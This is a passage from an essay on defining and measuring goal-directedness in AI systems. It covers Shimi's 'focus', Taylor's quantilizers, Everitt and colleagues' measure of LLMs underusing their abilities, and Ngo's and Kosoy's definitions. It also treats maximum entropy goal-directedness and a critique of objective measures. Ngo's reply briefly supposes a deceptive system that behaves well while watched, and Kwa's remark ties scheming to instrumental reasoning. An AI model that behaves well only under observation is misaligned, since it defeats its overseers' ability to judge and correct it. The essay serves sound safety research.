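The competence test separates ideal accomplishment from efficiency. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win, perhaps against a range of opponents, while efficiency includes how few moves the win takes. A definition should require only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, since a player who moves the pieces almost at random gives us no sign of wanting to win. Above that minimum, a weak player may want to win as much as a strong one. On Dennett's view, they differ in their beliefs about the game. The triangle that Orseau, McGill and Legg classified as an agent despite its clumsy route fits this part of the test.

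Efficiency, on the other hand, should rise with goal-directedness, because the intentional stance predicts that a system will take the best route it knows. We therefore have to measure efficiency against what a player knows and can do, not against perfect play. A weak player usually loses more often and also takes longer to win, so measuring against perfect play would make it count as less goal-directed after all, and the first half of the test would achieve nothing.

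Shimi had attempted something like this in June 2020, in a post called *Focus*. AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would still be trying to win. Shimi proposed measuring how hard a system tries by comparing its policy with all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can produce when states that satisfy the goal give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0. These include the poor policies from early in training. The closer the system's policy is to one of these, the greater its focus on the goal.

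Shimi saw two problems straight away. First, training can start from any policy, so if no training is required, the collection includes every policy and every system has maximal focus. Second, every system has maximal focus toward the trivial goal of being in any state at all. Shimi hoped to solve the first problem by requiring enough training to update the value of every state, and the second by giving trivial goals less weight.

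Shah agreed that a system can be goal-directed without being fully competent, but objected to the construction. Reinforcement learning at the time generalized very badly, and the simplest methods, which store a separate value for each situation, don't generalize at all. If training instead covers every situation, the resulting policy reflects information that the system being judged may lack. Suppose someone who loves sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A policy trained on every fruit would have avoided this one, so tasting it lowers the person's measured focus on sweet things, even though it was a sensible way to pursue them. Shimi accepted the point and had no better condition to propose.

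One of Tan Zhi-Xuan's co-authors suggested separating competence from effort, since an agent can search for plans skilfully but briefly, or badly but for a long time. Effort seems closer to what Shimi was after, because an agent can hold it back.

### Aiming below the maximum

The review gives one argument against tying efficiency to goal-directedness, based on Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few percent, whereas a maximizer picks the highest-ranked action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains this in *New paper* (2015).

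Suppose a trader is equally likely to make any of 100 trades, which earn $1, $2 and so on up to $100. The $100 trade also does $10,000 of damage to other people, which the utility function doesn't include.

| How the trade is chosen | Average profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| At random, like the trader | $50.50 | $100 |
| At random from the best 10% | $95.50 | $1,000 |
| The most profitable trade | $100 | $10,000 |

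The quantilizer makes $4.50 less profit than the maximizer but causes 90% less expected damage. Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% never causes more than 10 times the expected damage of the original distribution, and that no other method with this guarantee achieves more. The guarantee offers little protection if ordinary actions are already dangerous. It also weakens over repeated choices, because ten choices can make a harmful sequence up to 10^10 times as likely.

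The review describes quantilizers as an attempt to lower efficiency while keeping ideal accomplishment. If this works, the connection between efficiency and goal-directedness may have more to do with danger than with goals. But quantilizers fit the efficiency test rather well. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 100% merely imitates the trader, as *when to use quantilization* points out, so we can explain what it does without mentioning profit. As the percentage shrinks, it becomes more efficient, and profit explains more of its behavior. Taylor's work does show that a system can become much less harmful by giving up a little efficiency.

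### Measuring effort apart from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with Shah among the co-authors, measure efficiency against what a system is able to do. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capabilities − random return),

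where the return is the system's total reward on a task. Take an invented example in which models stack two out of five blocks to make the tallest tower they can. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. A model that could reach 17 cm with its skill at measuring, but builds 16.5 cm, scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsier model that could reach only 15.5 cm, and does, scores 1. It builds the lower tower but does all it can.

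The paper contrasts this with earlier approaches, including the review, and says they often equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in capability. This is partly true of the review. Its efficiency clause makes goal-directedness rise with a kind of performance, and the review doesn't explain how to correct for ability. But the review explicitly states, in its clause on ideal accomplishment, that the ability to achieve a goal is irrelevant beyond a minimum. The review also proposed no measure of its own.

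Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the models had to build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument. In others, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the arrangement or by building it despite random slips and distracting passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building. The researchers estimated what each model could do by testing each skill separately and simulating 10,000 attempts that made full use of those skills.

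Most models performed below their abilities, mainly because they took too few measurements. One reading of an 8 cm block had a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings would cut this to 0.2 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its ability. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable.

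All eight models are long superseded. Thomas Kwa noted in a LessWrong post titled *GDM paper* that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, so these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa also expected scheming to require a different kind of goal-directedness, more to do with instrumental reasoning.

Newer studies of other tasks still find models that gather too little information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose between two partners over 50 rounds. They often settled on one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when the other was better. But in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 mini did far more scanning and measuring early on than other models.

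A model with a low score may still pursue goals strongly. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), developers typically optimize agents to finish tasks with as few interactions as possible. A model that stops measuring early may be putting speed, which it learned to pursue in training, ahead of the tower the prompt asked for. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt.

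The gap could also come from difficulty in combining skills. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 61 models questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic, such as counting the electrical tools in a garage. The models typically solved both steps separately in nearly 75% of cases, but their median accuracy on the combined question was 42%. If random guessing scores about zero, Everitt and colleagues' formula would put goal-directedness at roughly 0.42 / 0.75 = 0.56. Yet Alazraki and colleagues attribute the gap to an unfamiliar mix of reasoning types, which is unrelated to effort. The measurement counts are therefore better evidence of slack than the scores, because a model that can measure a block once can measure it again.

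## How the proposed definitions score on the five tests

Shimi, Campolo and Collman applied their five tests to four proposals: Dennett's intentional stance, a version of it that uses expected utility maximization, six criteria from Richard Ngo, and a mathematical definition by Vanessa Kosoy. They gave their verdicts in words, and the table condenses them.

| Test | Intentional stance | Expected utility version | Ngo's six criteria | Kosoy's definition |
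|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goals are | Weak, relies on the everyday idea of a desire | Passes if simple explanations win | Built from the system's own concepts, hard to assess | A utility function plus a prior |
| Explainability | Strong | Not scored separately | Satisfactory | Clear only for perfect policies |
| Generalization | Good | Not scored separately | Good, given competence | Good, for a fixed goal |
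| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Not scored separately | Explicitly required | Not addressed |
| Competence | Good | Not scored separately | Good | Fits completely |

"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" discusses the expected utility version only under the first test, presumably because the results for Dennett's definition on the other four also apply to it. Shah's newsletter summary rates it higher than the review does, saying it passes all five tests, although nothing in the definition favors long-term goals.

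### Dennett's stance and its formal version

The intentional stance scores well, but "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that this may be because Dennett's book makes up so much of the literature behind the tests. The stance scores worst on the test about what goals are. The ordinary idea of a desire is enough to explain how people understand one another, but it doesn't settle whether "pick actions that start with the letter A" is a goal.

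The review's main criticism, that the stance isn't precise, falls outside the five tests. A "better" explanation could be one that takes less computation or one that makes fewer errors, and Dennett sets no limit on the errors. This matters because people see goals easily. ELIZA, a 1960s program, played a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. A paragraph is enough to explain how it worked, yet users soon became emotionally attached to it, which surprised its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum. People may be more careful when they watch a machine than when they talk to it. Marchesi and colleagues asked people to explain a humanoid robot's actions and found a slight preference for mechanical explanations.

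Ronny Fernandez's version makes goals precise by turning them into utility functions. It allows every utility function, but the review still passes it on the first test because, as Fernandez told Shah, a function that merely rewards whatever the system does is no better than the mechanical explanation. This argument works only if simple utility functions make better explanations, and the review leaves open how to measure that simplicity.

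### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, describes a goal-directed system by six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses among these plans by the value of their outcomes.
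- **Scale:** its choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long times.
- **Coherence:** it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans when circumstances change, instead of repeating old patterns.

A chess program is strong on planning and consequentialism, but it has no self-awareness and its goals don't extend beyond the board, so the criteria give it several ratings rather than a single score.

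This is the only proposal that addresses all five tests. Its weak point is that nobody can yet say exactly what a system's concepts are, which has always been a problem for Ngo's account of goals. "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" found no other source that makes self-awareness a condition of goal-directedness, so it did not turn self-awareness into a test. On scale, Ngo points out that humanity took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many people invented slightly better tools or explored slightly further. A large number of AI systems with modest goals could presumably have a similar effect, even if each scored low on scale.

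"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" objected only that Ngo's criteria concern how goal-directedness emerges, and so help less than Dennett's intentional stance in predicting what a system will do. Ngo replied that a definition is more useful if it helps predict the behavior of systems nobody has observed yet from how people train them. No artificial general intelligence existed to study at the time, a deceptive system might behave well while people watched it, and anyone who built a dangerous system would need to know what to change in its training.

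Shimi agreed with the last point, but wanted researchers to first find a definition they could check in a given system, by looking inside it if necessary, and only then study which training produces goal-directedness. Ngo thought researchers had to do both together, adjusting a tentative definition as they found examples and counterexamples, preferably among systems that people could build. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors first recognized tuberculosis by its symptoms, and changed their minds about which patients had the disease after they found the bacterium.

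### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy proposes that a policy shows intelligence in pursuing a goal if no simple policy does as well. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, measures how simple something is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very low K because a short program can print them, while the record of a million coin tosses has a K of about a million.

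A goal here consists of a utility function U and a prior ζ, which gives the probabilities of the various ways the environment might work. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some goal for which every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a standard starting point that gives more weight to simpler environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from it. The first two terms on the right are therefore roughly the cost of describing the goal. If the goal costs 100 bits and g is 50, no program shorter than 150 bits can match π.

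Shah's twitching robot scores low on this definition, as it should. Every policy matches itself, so π's own description must also be at least g bits longer than the goal's. "Keep twitching" is a very short program, so g must be close to zero.

Kosoy gave a short proof that if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher g has the higher expected utility. Suppose the goal takes 100 bits to describe, and the highest g that fits is 50 for π₁ and 20 for π₂.

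1. Any policy that matches π₁ takes at least 150 bits.
2. π₂ doesn't reach a g of 50, so some policy that matches π₂ takes fewer than 150 bits. Call it the rival.
3. The rival is too short to match π₁, so it has less expected utility than π₁.
4. π₂ has no more expected utility than the rival, so it also has less than π₁.

Efficiency therefore rises with g, as the competence test requires.

The explainability test is harder for this definition. If g is infinite, no program can match the policy, so the policy must be optimal and we know it will do as well as possible. If g is finite, the definition only sets a minimum length for the policy's description, and this minimum rises with g. "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" expects the opposite, since a policy that is easy to explain by its goal should have a short description. This worry seems justified, because K allows any program, including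 one that contains the goal and works out how to achieve it. If a short program of that kind reproduces the policy, g must be small.

K also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, even if a single move took longer than the age of the universe. That program would match any chess champion, so no champion could have a high g for the goal of winning at chess. The definition is exact, but it is hard to apply to a real system because no general method can compute K.

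Shimi, Campolo and Collman nevertheless named Kosoy's definition and the expected utility version of the intentional stance as the two most promising proposals. Their own verdicts don't support this choice, since Ngo's criteria address every test and neither favorite addresses far-sightedness. Both favorites have a mathematical form, which is not among the five tests and so amounts to a sixth. It is still reasonable to want one, because a formula can give an answer that its author didn't expect, while a verbal definition can usually be interpreted to give the expected answer.

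### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Later in 2021, Shimi worked on a formal treatment in "Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness", aiming to summarize a system's complete behavior in a few quantities. The most complete later formalization of the intentional stance is *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), from MacDermott and colleagues. MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions if we assume it optimizes a given utility function.

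We first need a model of how a system with that goal would behave. A perfect optimizer would be too strict a model, because less capable systems can have goals too. So for each level of expected utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). If β is 0, it chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always takes the best action, and if β is negative, it prefers bad ones. Then

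MEG = the maximum over β of the average of (ln p_β − ln p_random),

where p_β and p_random are the probabilities that the model and random choice give to what the system actually does. Over several decisions, the differences add up.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. With β = ln 2, the model mouse matches the real one, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, and no other β gives better predictions. The average log probability the model assigns to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that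 always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no accident either, though the researchers mention that one could make this score negative.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. They first added random moves to a good policy. MEG for the grid's actual reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of choices were random to 0.20 at 50% and almost zero at 80%. They then enlarged the goal and measured MEG for an optimal policy at each size.

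| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This is why the scores in the middle column mostly fall as the goal grows, although they rise slightly at four squares. The last column stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better. The search for such a function can miss the best one, as the first row shows.

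### MEG on the five tests

MEG appeared almost four years after the review, so the review's authors did not score it and the verdicts here are not theirs.

The result on the test of what goals are depends on which variables we choose. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's objection again. MacDermott and colleagues leave the actions out and let utility depend on, for example, the state of the world. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Leaving out a variable that is relevant to the system's goal can make the score misleadingly low.

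MEG compares a goal-based explanation of a system with chance, but the explainability test requires comparing it with a mechanistic explanation. A robot that always steps right gets the maximum score for the goal of being as far right as possible, even though the rule "always step right" predicts its behavior just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison of agents with devices was closer to what the test requires.

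Varying the environment helps, since a mouse that always turns right scores zero for wanting cheese when the cheese is on its left half the time. But MEG covers only the situations where it is measured, so it doesn't show whether the system would adapt to others. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG while deliberately changing the environment, but leave this to future work.

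Far-sightedness doesn't raise a system's MEG score, and may lower it. If a system can affect a remote outcome only through a nearer one, it provably scores at least as high for the nearer one. Suppose studying affects a student's grade only through what the student knows on the day of the exam. The student then scores at least as high for wanting that knowledge as for wanting the grade. This helps in detecting long-term goals, because the evidence shows up early, but it also means MEG can't easily distinguish a student who wants the grade from one who just wants to know the subject.

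MEG rises with efficiency, but it doesn't separate effort from ability. Every optimal policy in the CliffWorld table scored above 16, while a policy with 10% random moves scored 2.4. A weak chess player who tries hard will look less goal-directed than a strong one. Everitt and colleagues later addressed this problem by estimating abilities separately. Longer tasks also allow higher scores, so comparing two systems' scores on different tasks means little.

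### The case against an objective measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that no such measure can be objective. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy for getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random seems to pursue cheese perfectly. The same is true of a stone that wants cheese but can't move, and of a mouse near a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns.

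MEG is zero in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards a utility function it can't affect, which covers the missing cheese. The proof also covers the black hole, because it requires only that every policy yield the same expected utility, which is true there too. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof may not apply to the black hole, depending on what counts as affecting the utility function, since the mouse's moves do change where it goes. The stone has only one option, so no model can predict it better than chance.

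In a grid without cheese, zero is also the highest score available, so it shows only that all behaviors there are equally goal-directed, not that the mouse lacks the goal. However, MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese, and we would have to put it somewhere with cheese to find out.

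The objection about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities by changing what we offer the mouse, but there is always a finer distinction that we haven't tested. In a small example from CliffWorld, with four goal squares, MEG was nearly twice as high for a narrower goal as for the reward the researchers had set.

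MEG can't adequately model two mice that can each smell the cheese and see what the other does. If they are competing and one walks away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse requires knowing what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects in turn. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG treats the second mouse as part of the environment, which is reasonable only if that mouse wouldn't change its strategy if the first mouse changed its own. Even with a single agent, MacDermott and colleagues expect that MEG may take too much computation in complex settings.

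Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but concede that their choice of classifier may explain the result. They also gave the classifiers only weights, whereas the probes that found traces of plans in the maze experiments used a network's activity while it ran.

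They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this when they say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. But a result can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, and everyone who measures it against the road gets the same number. People have not agreed on a set of variables for goals the way they have agreed to measure a car's speed against the road.

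*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. This would be difficult with Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow, without knowing that it is looking for cheese. Dyeing the cheese blue would reveal the difference, but an experimenter would think to try this only if they already suspected that color mattered.
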